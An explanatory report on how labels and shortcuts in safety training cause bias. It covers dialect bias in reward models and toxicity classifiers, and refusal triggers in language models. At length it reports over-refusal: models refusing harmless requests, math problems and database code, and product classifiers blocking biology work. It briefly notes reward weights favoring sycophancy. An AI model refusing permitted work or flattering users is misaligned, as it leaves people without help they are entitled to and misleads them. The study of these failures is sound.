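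Some of the fall may come from the rewriting itself. Linguistics students who speak AAE had earlier rated text produced by the spelling rules at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model might do worse on any text that reads oddly, whatever the dialect. Testing the same prompts with equally heavy changes unrelated to AAE would help separate these explanations.

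The same doubt applies more strongly to the study's other finding that reward models prefer mainstream English in itself. When Mire and colleagues compared the two versions of the same RewardBench answers, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them AAE tweets that somebody had later rewritten in mainstream English. This time six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference.

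Both sets of texts have flaws. In the RewardBench pairs, the African American English (AAE) is an artificial rewrite of the mainstream English. In most of the human-written pairs, the mainstream English is the rewrite and may be the stiffer of the two. The human-written texts also had no prompts, although reward models normally score answers to a prompt. The results therefore don't establish whether reward models generally score AAE lower, and the rewriting probably exaggerates the preference for mainstream English that every model showed on RewardBench.

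Reward models also gave higher scores to mainstream answers when the prompt was in AAE. This may not harm anyone. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that wrote in AAE less desirable than one that wrote in standard English, so someone who asks a question in AAE may be happy with a good answer in mainstream English. The loss of accuracy seems more serious, because users are worse off if the model learns to give them wrong answers.

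A newer test found no consistent penalty for AAE. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same reasoning problems in standard English and in AAE, each with its correct answer. Eight showed a significant average difference, but the differences were small, and across the models they favored standard English on algorithms and AAE on logic and planning. When Yang scored single words and word fragments without context, those found only in dialect texts received higher scores than those found only in standard English.

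Yang's result does not contradict the fall in accuracy, because only the dialect of the question changed, while the answer stayed the same. This kind of difference cancels in the RLHF formula. The result is evidence against the idea that reward models give AAE lower scores wherever it appears, but it doesn't show whether they rank the answers to an AAE question correctly.

Reward models seem to have a problem with words for groups of people, much like the one Dixon and colleagues found in their classifier. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model, "homosexuals" received one of the very lowest scores, along with fragments of computer code. The researchers also compared the models'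 rankings with those from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among visitors but had an average rank of 6,591 among the reward models.

Christian and colleagues suspect such words mostly appear in answers that annotators reject as harmful, which would be the Wikipedia problem again. The question is unusual, though, and a low score for a bare noun does not mean a reward model will mark down a helpful answer that contains it. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) instead used short phrases that identify a person's race or gender. It found bias in reward models with several architectures, all trained on open datasets, which suggests the models learned the bias from the data.

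### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

None of these tests of reward models shows what a language model would learn from them. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested this by putting a known bias into the preference labels. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other by men. The descriptions of people differed only in names and pronouns. When a label went against the gender stereotype, the researchers reversed it with probability q, and they repeated the experiment with increasing values of q.

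They trained ordinary neural reward models on these labels, used the reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers, and fine-tuned language models on those answers. As q rose, the language models recommended jobs that fit the stereotype much more often. They also began to favor films that matched the user's gender, although the biased labels covered only jobs. Results were similar for all three language models tested: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

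Because the researchers controlled the bias and changed only its size, this is much stronger evidence that language models inherit bias from reward models than simply finding bias in both. The experiment still differs considerably from detoxification, because the bias concerned gender, the researchers added it deliberately, and the language models learned from a fixed set of selected answers instead of through RLHF. A bias that enters by accident may be less consistent and harder for a reward model to learn.

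In the closest experiment on dialect, *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) used three methods to train Meta's Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's collection of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They showed the model a tweet in African American English (AAE) or its standard English equivalent, followed by "He is", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each of a set of personality traits. The original model linked AAE to both very favorable and very unfavorable traits, and none of the three methods changed this pattern much. One method used a reward model that lost 5 points of accuracy on AAE in the test by Mire and colleagues.

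This is only weak evidence that dialect bias does not pass from reward models to language models. The main runs made only one pass through the preference data, and the test measured the traits the model associates with speakers, not the quality of its answers to them. The result does show that a language model can have a dialect bias before any reward model is involved. Yang's measurements also support this. On average, nine models without safety training had a loss per token about 0.56 higher on AAE versions of problems than on standard ones.

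Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang trained a language model with the reward models they tested. Biased labels can pass bias on through a reward model, but it is uncertain how much current reward models worsen answers to people who write in African American English (AAE).

### Correcting the labels, the data or the classifier

If a classifier causes the error, developers can correct the classifier or rely on it less. The steering formula shows why correcting it is better. Suppose new labels raise the score of the misjudged sentence from 0.6 to 0.8. At w = 10, this shrinks the gap between the two harmless sentences from a factor of 58 to about 3. Cutting w from 10 to 3 without correcting the classifier would shrink the gap about as much, but the toxic sentence would then be only 27 times rarer instead of 59,049 times.

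Dixon and colleagues addressed identity words by adding harmless text without changing the labels. They took 4,620 passages containing the most affected words from Wikipedia articles, enough to make those words no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. People confirmed 99.5% of a sample of 1,000 as nontoxic, so hardly any of the added text needed checking.

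The test used sentence templates such as "I am a" followed by an identity word, and compared each word's false positive rate with the overall rate. The sum of these differences fell by 29%. It rose by 5% in a control version with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages added, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the amount of data. Overall, the classifier still distinguished toxic from harmless comments about as well as before. But false positive rates still varied between words, and the method requires someone to list the affected words beforehand.

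Adding harmless examples is harder for AAE, because annotators must first recognize that the AAE text is harmless. The experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that telling annotators the likely dialect would be an easy improvement. Having AAE speakers do the labeling would be better.

Even labels from AAE speakers would not always be right for a classifier meant for a language model. Members of a group may use a reclaimed insult in a friendly way with each other, but a chatbot belongs to no group, so the correct label for a person's tweet can be wrong for the same words written by a model. The speaker's own meaning seems the right standard for filtering training data, which determines what language the model can learn, but developers may reasonably be stricter when filtering the model's output.

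*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares correcting the labels with methods that keep the original ones. It uses the larger of the two tweet collections, with the spam removed. One method, debiased training, trains the classifier together with a simple model whose only input is the tweet's probable dialect. This encourages the classifier to learn from other features of the tweet. The simple model is discarded after training. Another method trains only on the hardest third of the tweets, those whose labels a classifier predicted with little confidence throughout training. A crude rule is less likely to get these tweets right.

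To correct labels, the researchers took tweets in African American English that were labeled toxic and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, rewrite them in White-Aligned English. If a classifier labeled the rewrite harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers read 50 of the relabeled tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes on average.

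| Training data or method | False positives on AAE tweets | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

The last two columns come from other tweets, whose authors had stated their race. Correcting the labels reduced the gap between the two groups from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Debiased training reduced it to 5.1 points, no better than training on a random third of the data. Training on the hardest third considerably lowered false positives on AAE but left the gap between the groups almost unchanged. Another way of selecting tweets narrowed the gap to 4.3 points without lowering false positives on AAE.

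The size of the advantage is uncertain. The false positive rates rely on test labels that Zhou and colleagues did not correct, so they don't reflect cases where a classifier rightly passes an AAE tweet mislabeled as toxic. The comparison between authors avoids this problem but is valid only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often. GPT-3 may also have removed real insults while rewriting, which would make some of the new labels wrong. The researchers advise against using this automatic method in practice and recommend human translations and AAE-speaking annotators. Still, correcting 12% of the toxic labels on AAE tweets, even crudely, reduced dialect bias more than any of the methods that left the labels unchanged.

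False positives on harmless mentions of minorities were easier to reduce. Training on the hardest third cut the rate on tweets with inoffensive identity words from 10.2% to 6.3%, without changing any labels. This is consistent with errors on identity words coming mainly from an unbalanced sample and errors on AAE coming largely from the labels. The test included only 602 such tweets, so the exact figures are uncertain.

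Correcting every label is often impractical, especially in preference data, where annotators seldom record why they preferred an answer. Gaebler and colleagues instead limit what a reward model can learn from bad labels. A language model scores each answer on separate behaviors, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights learned from the preference data. One score measures whether the model treats comparable people differently, but none records which gender benefits, so the reward model has no direct way to learn to favor stereotyped recommendations. In the job experiment, language models trained with this kind of reward changed little as the researchers added more bias to the labels.

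Developers can also inspect the weights. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted them to preferences produced by Gemma, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) received a positive weight, even though the written principles behind the preferences discouraged it. After they replaced that weight with a penalty, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether users said they liked it.

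It is less clear that this would help with AAE. A language model still scores each behavior, and if it misclassifies AAE as rude, the error will enter the reward through the rudeness score. Developers would first have to check the scores on matched texts in both dialects, as Mire and colleagues did for whole reward models.

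## Refusals triggered by harmless features of a request

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may learn to refuse because of a topic or phrase that many harmless requests share, even when every training label is correct.

### Rules that work only on familiar data

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. Their simplest example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It correctly sorted new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when position no longer indicated the shape.

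Developers usually test a model on a random portion of the data that they kept out of training. This test shows whether the model has just memorized its examples, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, because the held-out data contain the same coincidences as the training data. Finding a shortcut takes test data that differ systematically from the training data, such as images with stars in the corners where moons appeared during training. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help, because cows mostly stand on grass in large photo collections as well as small ones. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

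Harmful requests also contain many harmless features. For example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers, is harmful because of the deception. But it also mentions making a video and endorsing a product, and it may open with "Can you help me". Fine-tuning a model to refuse this request raises the probability of a refusal given the whole text, because the training example doesn't identify which words made the request harmful.

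A small calculation shows how the blame spreads. Let a model decide whether to refuse from two features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

ln(P(refuse) / P(answer)) = b + w₁ × (harmful intent) + w₂ × (topic).

Suppose the topic and the harmful intent always occur together in the training data. The model's fit to the data then depends only on the sum of w₁ and w₂, and training that starts both weights at zero raises them equally. If training ends with b = −4 and both weights at 4, the model refuses 98% of harmful requests on the topic and 2% of harmless requests on other topics. It also refuses half of the harmless requests on the topic, because −4 + 4 = 0 gives even odds of refusal.

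Adding thousands of ordinary requests on other topics would not correct this, because they contain neither feature and so don't affect how the 8 points are divided between the two weights. Adding a few harmless requests on the topic would correct it, because the model can fit them only by lowering w₂ and raising w₁. Real language models are far more complicated, but the calculation gives a testable prediction that the choice of harmless examples should matter more than their number.

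### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues tested this idea in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They define a "refusal trigger" as what remains of a harmful training request without the signs of harmful intent. To extract the triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request, then rewrite the request to keep those events while changing as little as possible. They submitted the rewritten version to GPT-4o as a new request and repeated the extraction if the model refused to answer.

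One harmful request asks how to force open a locked office filing cabinet and steal confidential papers. Its trigger asks how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three increasing distances from it. Level 1 rewrites paraphrase the trigger, level 2 rewrites may drop one of its elements (here the word "legally"), and level 3 rewrites may drop any of them. The level 3 rewrite here asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office environment.

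The researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B from which somebody had already removed most of the tendency to refuse. The training minimized

α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with answers).

With α = 1, the fine-tuning data contained only refusals. The model then refused all of the triggers and 96% of their level 3 versions, which is unsurprising because refusing everything fits such data perfectly. The mixed setting, α = 0.2, is more informative. The model refused 71.4% of the triggers, 70.6% of the level 1 versions, 64.3% at level 2 and 45.4% at level 3, compared with 2% to 4% at every distance before fine-tuning. A different training method, applied to the older Llama 2, gave a similar decline from 67% to 32%.

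Refusals became rarer as the wording moved away from the training requests, as one would expect if the model had tied refusal to the harmless parts of those requests. Yet even the level 3 versions, which share little with the originals, were refused more than twenty times as often as before training. The word "legally" in the filing-cabinet request did little to prevent refusals of that kind of wording, since the model refused triggers more often than any other texts.

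In a second test, the researchers gave harmless requests from Koala, a collection of dialogues, to a Llama 2 model trained on refusals alone. They compared the model's hidden states for each request with those for the triggers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. Refused requests were more similar to their nearest triggers than answered requests were, whether the researchers counted the nearest 5 triggers or the nearest 20.

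This result is weaker than the first. A trigger is by design very similar to the harmful request it came from, so the refused requests may simply resemble harmful requests in general. Also measuring how similar the refused requests are to the original harmful requests would have shown whether the triggers explain anything beyond that resemblance.

### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

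If the choice of harmless examples matters, examples made from the triggers should work well. To test this, the researchers trained the model on the same harmful requests twice, once with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a widely used training set, and once with 248 harmless examples made from the triggers. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

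| Llama 3 8B, uncensored version | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| General dialogue (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Grade-school math | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database code | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard questions from OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
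| **Harmful requests not refused** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful half of JailbreakBench | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples worked much better on every kind of harmless request, although there were about ninety times fewer of them. But they also increased the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, from an average of 0.5% across the three harmful sets to 4.4%.

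*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* overstates the benefit in one place, where it describes refusals as falling below their level before safety training. None of the five refusal rates in the table fell below that level. The model refused three and a half times as often as before safety training on the hard OR-Bench questions, and more than five times as often on the harmless half of JailbreakBench. Across all four combinations of model and training method in the paper, refusals fell below the starting level in only 2 of 20 comparisons. The matched examples reversed much of the increase in refusals caused by safety training, but seldom all of it.

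A further comparison gives good evidence that matching was responsible. When the researchers replaced the matched examples with their level 2 or level 3 rewrites, refusals of Koala requests rose from 21% to 55% with level 2 and 60% with level 3. The level 3 rewrites did no better than Alpaca, and dropping a single element from each example removed most of the advantage. The rewrites also made the model a little better at refusing harmful requests, with failures on SORRY-Bench falling from 8% to about 4%.

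The figure for grade-school math fits the explanation less well. Arithmetic problems have hardly anything in common with burglary or fake testimonials, yet the model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all of them. The researchers point to words such as "inject" and "drop", which are ordinary in database code and alarming elsewhere, but that does not account for math. The harmful requests and the Alpaca instructions came from different collections with different styles, so the model might have learned a cruder shortcut, which was to answer whatever looked like Alpaca and refuse everything else. Matched examples would remove that shortcut too, because they are written like the harmful requests. Math refusals also varied widely with the set-up. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 refused 30% of the problems after the same training with Alpaca, and Llama 3 refused none when trained with reinforcement learning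 instead of fine-tuning.

### When the first word decides

A shortcut can be unrelated to the subject of a request. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. They counted the opening words of requests in VLGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests that developers use for safety fine-tuning. "Share" opened only unsafe requests, for which the correct answer was a refusal. The word therefore predicted refusal perfectly within this collection, even though it is harmless and the labels were right.

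Rewording safe requests to begin with "Share" caused models with safety training to refuse most of them. Before this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, refused 0.36% of the safe requests, with or without the rewording. After safety fine-tuning on VLGuard, it refused 4.48% of the original requests and 91.76% of the reworded ones. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter version refused 4.84% and 92.63%, respectively. Because the rewording made no difference before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning must have given the word its effect. Hiding the word from the fine-tuned model also lowered the probability of a refusal.

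The normal test would have missed this shortcut. A refusal rate of 4.48% on VLGuard's own safe requests looks acceptable, but those requests come from the same source as the training data, so they rarely expose it. Shortcuts can also lead a model to answer harmful requests that it should refuse.

Rebalancing the opening words would remove one shortcut but leave any others in place, possibly with more influence. There probably are others, because the fine-tuned 7B model refused 69% of safe requests from a second collection that had not been reworded, compared with 15% before safety training. Chen and colleagues instead dropped the refusals from training and used machine unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. In one version, training pushes the hidden states for unsafe requests towards random values. Training never presents a refusal as the correct answer, so the model cannot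 learn which words go with one.

With this method, the model refused 7.56% of the safe requests that began with "Share", and its accuracy on ordinary questions about images fell by at most two percentage points. However, it refused only 5% of unsafe requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. It may also give irrelevant answers to safe requests that it mistakes for unsafe ones, and a refusal rate does not count those. The small loss of accuracy suggests that this is uncommon on ordinary questions, though it may be more common on questions close to unsafe subjects.

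### Paired tests and current rates

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so a test of safety training needs harmless requests too. The most useful ones look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. If a test pairs this with a question about killing a person, a model that decides only by the word "kill" will treat both questions alike and get one wrong.

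XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea with 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe counterparts, all written by hand, which keeps the quality high and the test small. OR-Bench generates prompts automatically, which makes it much larger. It has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories that models often reject, including a subset that even strong models find hard, and a separate set of toxic prompts so that a model cannot score well by answering everything. JailbreakBench has a harmful and a harmless half in the same format.

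Developers now report over-refusal in some of their system cards, the documents they publish about tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, compares several of the company's models on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. It gives results with and without the claude.ai website's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation.

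| Model | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

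These rates are very low. In all four models, the system prompt increased both safe handling of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, so the trade-off still exists, but it is favorable. For Fable 5.1, the prompt prevented about 49 failures per 1,000 harmful requests and added about 3 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones.

The measured rate of refusing harmless requests depends heavily on the test. Anthropic uses harmless requests about sensitive subjects, whereas the hard part of OR-Bench contains requests selected because models refuse them. *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses spoken requests that merely seem harmful, and Google's Gemini 2.5, now an older model, refused 66.2% of them on average. Averages over many subjects can also hide a problem in one of them. In tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than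 its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the harmless ones.

Counting refusals has become harder. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons. A search for stock phrases will therefore miss more refusals in newer models. Some metrics also ignore over-refusal. For its hardest safety tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly reports how often the model avoided producing forbidden content, and a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

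The rates in the table also leave out the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs around its models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched in June, these safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had set them cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but to trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Outside testers triggered them more often. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all its questions about biology and cybersecurity.

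Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August. Fable 5.1 also blocks defensive programming work less often than Fable 5 did, though still more often than Opus 5, and Anthropic expects that it will still block some harmless uses.

A biologist who wants help with harmless work therefore learns little from Fable 5's refusal rate of 0.01%. The language model hardly ever refused, but a separate classifier in the product sometimes stopped it from answering. Training the language model on matched examples would not change what the classifier blocks. Anthropic would have to improve the classifier or raise the score at which it intervenes, which would mean accepting more risk.

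### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough change that OpenAI made for GPT-5. It starts with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, one worded like an engineering exercise and the other like a plain request for instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the exercise in full and refused the other. Either response might be defensible, but both requests were for the same information, so o3 must have been reacting to the wording.

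Safe-completion training rewards a model for what its answer contains. It first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s,

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Take a question that is dangerous only if the answer goes into detail. A detailed answer might have h = 1 but s = 0, and earns nothing. A bare refusal is safe, with s = 1, but has h near 0 and also earns almost nothing. A general overview with h = 0.5 and s = 1 earns 0.5, so the model learns to write that. Multiplication is essential here. If the reward were the sum of h and s, the dangerous answer would earn as much as the bare refusal, and a slightly less dangerous one would earn more.

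This reward penalizes over-refusal, because refusing a harmless request scores low on helpfulness whatever words the request contains. But it can correct the shortcut of refusing requests that begin with "Share" only if training includes harmless requests that begin with that word. The scores also come from other models, whose errors can carry over into the model being trained.

OpenAI compared the two approaches on a smaller model similar to its o4-mini, keeping the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other training data the same. A model graded the answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when it was clearly harmless or malicious. On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose by more than a point for malicious prompts but only slightly for harmless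 ones.

The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety information 2. But human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the new approach. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

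These results are better evidence about borderline and malicious requests than about over-refusal. The main measure for harmless prompts is average helpfulness, which rose only a little and would also rise if the model wrote better answers without refusing less. The new reward was introduced along with new example responses, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Testing on OR-Bench or XSTest before and after would show more directly whether the model still refuses because of harmless wording.

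Making refusals more helpful is a separate goal from reducing mistaken ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. This should make a mistaken refusal less frustrating, but the person who asked a harmless question still won't get the answer.

Safe completions can also give some legitimate users less help than before. When asked the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give the figures that o3 had given. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. o3's answer would have been more useful to a professional preparing a licensed display.

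## Why correcting one shortcut can worsen another error

Models often learn several shortcuts, and removing one can make a model worse on cases where that shortcut happened to give the right answer. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this effect after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They studied it in image classifiers, where researchers can control the shortcuts exactly.

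In UrbanCars, Li and colleagues' main test, a neural network classifies a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and put an object beside it, such as a stop sign or a cow. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the 8,000 training images. The object also matched in 95%, independently of the background. Neither matched in 0.25% of the images, or about 20. The test images contained every combination equally often.

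One remedy the researchers tried was group-robust training, which divides the training images into groups and concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst. If the backgrounds are labeled, for example, one group is urban cars against rural backgrounds. The table shows accuracy on three kinds of test image.

| Training method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
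|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group-robust, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group-robust, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group-robust, both labels | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Correcting only the background shortcut lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on images where only the object misleads, and raised it by 11 points on images where both do. The images that lost accuracy were 19 times as common in the training data as those that gained it. Using labels for both shortcuts worked much better, although accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

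### Losing accidental help

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model. Each image has a true feature (here the car) and several shortcuts, and each of these has a weight. The model classifies an image correctly if its margin is above zero:

margin = weight of the true feature + weights of uncorrected shortcuts that point to the right answer − weights of uncorrected shortcuts that point to the wrong one.

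The weights come from the training data. In one version of the model, which assumes that the features vary independently within each class, a feature that matches the label a share p of the time gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). A shortcut that matches the label 95% of the time therefore gets a weight of ln 19, or about 2.9. Training on edited images in which the shortcut matches the label only half the time corrects it by reducing its weight to ln 1 = 0.

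Suppose the car has a weight of 1, the background 1.5 and the object 1. The margins are then:

| Which shortcuts mislead | No correction | Object corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the background | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Only the object | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When only the background misleads, the margin starts at 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the model answers correctly, but only because the object shortcut helps. Correcting the model's reliance on the object lowers the margin to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The model now gets these examples wrong, so the correction has moved harm to this group.

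The worst case, where both shortcuts mislead, improves from −1.5 to −0.5 but is still an error. Correcting the object alone has therefore fixed no wrong answers and made some right answers wrong. It helps only once somebody corrects the background too. Alavi proves that in this model a further correction never lowers accuracy in the worst group, so a developer who tracks only that group would miss the damage to other groups.

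A correction turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and the margin was no larger than the shortcut's weight. Correcting only some of the shortcuts is enough to get every group right if the true feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. For example, if the object's weight were 0.8 instead of 1, correcting the background alone would leave a margin of at least 0.2 in every group.

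It therefore makes sense for developers to correct the strongest shortcuts first, but they may not know which those are. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *MiMu* that image classifiers relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and warn that removing shortcuts blindly may leave the strongest in place.

In the linear model, correcting for the object shortcut does not change the weight given to the background. Accuracy can therefore fall on images with misleading backgrounds even though the model relies on backgrounds no more than before. Li and colleagues describe such losses as greater reliance on the other shortcut, but a drop in accuracy alone does not prove that reliance increased.

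One result does suggest a real change in what the network relies on. CutMix, a general training technique that pastes patches of one image into another, raised accuracy from 86.4% to 91.8% on images where only the object misleads. But accuracy fell from 28.4% to 10.1% on images where both the object and the background mislead. It should have risen there too if the network had only come to rely less on the object, so the network had probably come to rely more on the background or less on the car.

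A remedy can also suppress true features along with shortcuts. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that this sometimes happens with regularization, a general penalty on what a model learns. In the linear model, weakening the true feature would lower the margin in every group.

### Bad edits

Developers increasingly use one AI model to edit training examples and another to check the edits. The checker may wrongly accept an edit that changes the feature the label describes, such as one that replaces a sedan with a truck but keeps the label "urban".

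If the data are noisy, the linear model can tolerate some bad edits. Suppose the true feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and the one uncorrected shortcut agrees 60% of the time. If a share δ of the edits are bad, the true feature agrees only 0.8 × (1 − δ) + 0.2 × δ of the time. The true feature still outweighs the shortcut if this is above 0.6, which means δ must be below a third. If the shortcut agrees 75% of the time, the limit falls to about 8%.

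In noiseless data, a single bad edit can undo the repair. Suppose the car and the background always match the label in training, and developers have corrected only the object. A bad edit then adds a truck on an urban background with the label "urban". A model that fits every training image must label this one "urban". It can't distinguish the edited image from a real photo of a truck in a city, so it will label that photo "urban" too, although the correct label is "country".

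In Alavi's simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero as soon as the model fit it. A genuine training image with a misleading background would lead the model to give the car some weight again. Regularization also helps because the model no longer has to fit every example.

### Tests on deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, so Alavi also trained them to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each shortcut matched the correct animal 95% of the time. Without corrections, the networks were 99.2% accurate on images like those in training and 0% accurate in the worst group. Correcting all four shortcuts raised accuracy in the worst group to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% possible from the animals alone.

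Alavi tried every combination of corrections and measured how each additional one changed accuracy in each group. About 73% of these changes were statistically significant, and 97.6% of the significant ones went in the direction the linear model predicts. When a correction removed a helpful shortcut while a misleading one remained, accuracy fell by 33 points on average.

Contrary to one prediction, groups in which developers had already corrected every misleading shortcut lost an average of 8.5 points after a further correction. Alavi attributes this to images in which the animal was hard to recognize and the networks had used a shortcut to get the right answer. The networks were generally poor at recognizing the animals, which probably made all the losses larger than they would be for a more capable model.

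The losses were much smaller in a more realistic test, where a pretrained network had to tell landbirds from waterbirds and the background and a watermark served as shortcuts. Correcting the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%.

Bad edits did more damage. When 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class, correcting only the background gave 63.4% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below the accuracy with no correction. Unlike in the noiseless simulation, one bad edit was not enough to ruin these networks.

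### Remedies that need group labels

Besides group-robust training, developers can reweight the data so that rare groups count for more, or drop images from common groups until all groups are the same size. When the groups are the same size, the shortcut is right only half the time, so it no longer helps the model predict the label.

Another option is last-layer retraining, which keeps the features a network has learned and retrains only its final layer on balanced data. This takes little compute, but it works only if the network already represents the true feature. When Alavi retrained only the last layer, using edited images instead of balanced groups, accuracy in the worst group reached 95.7% on the birds but only 19.0% on the cats and dogs. The network for cats and dogs was trained from scratch and never learned to represent the animals well.

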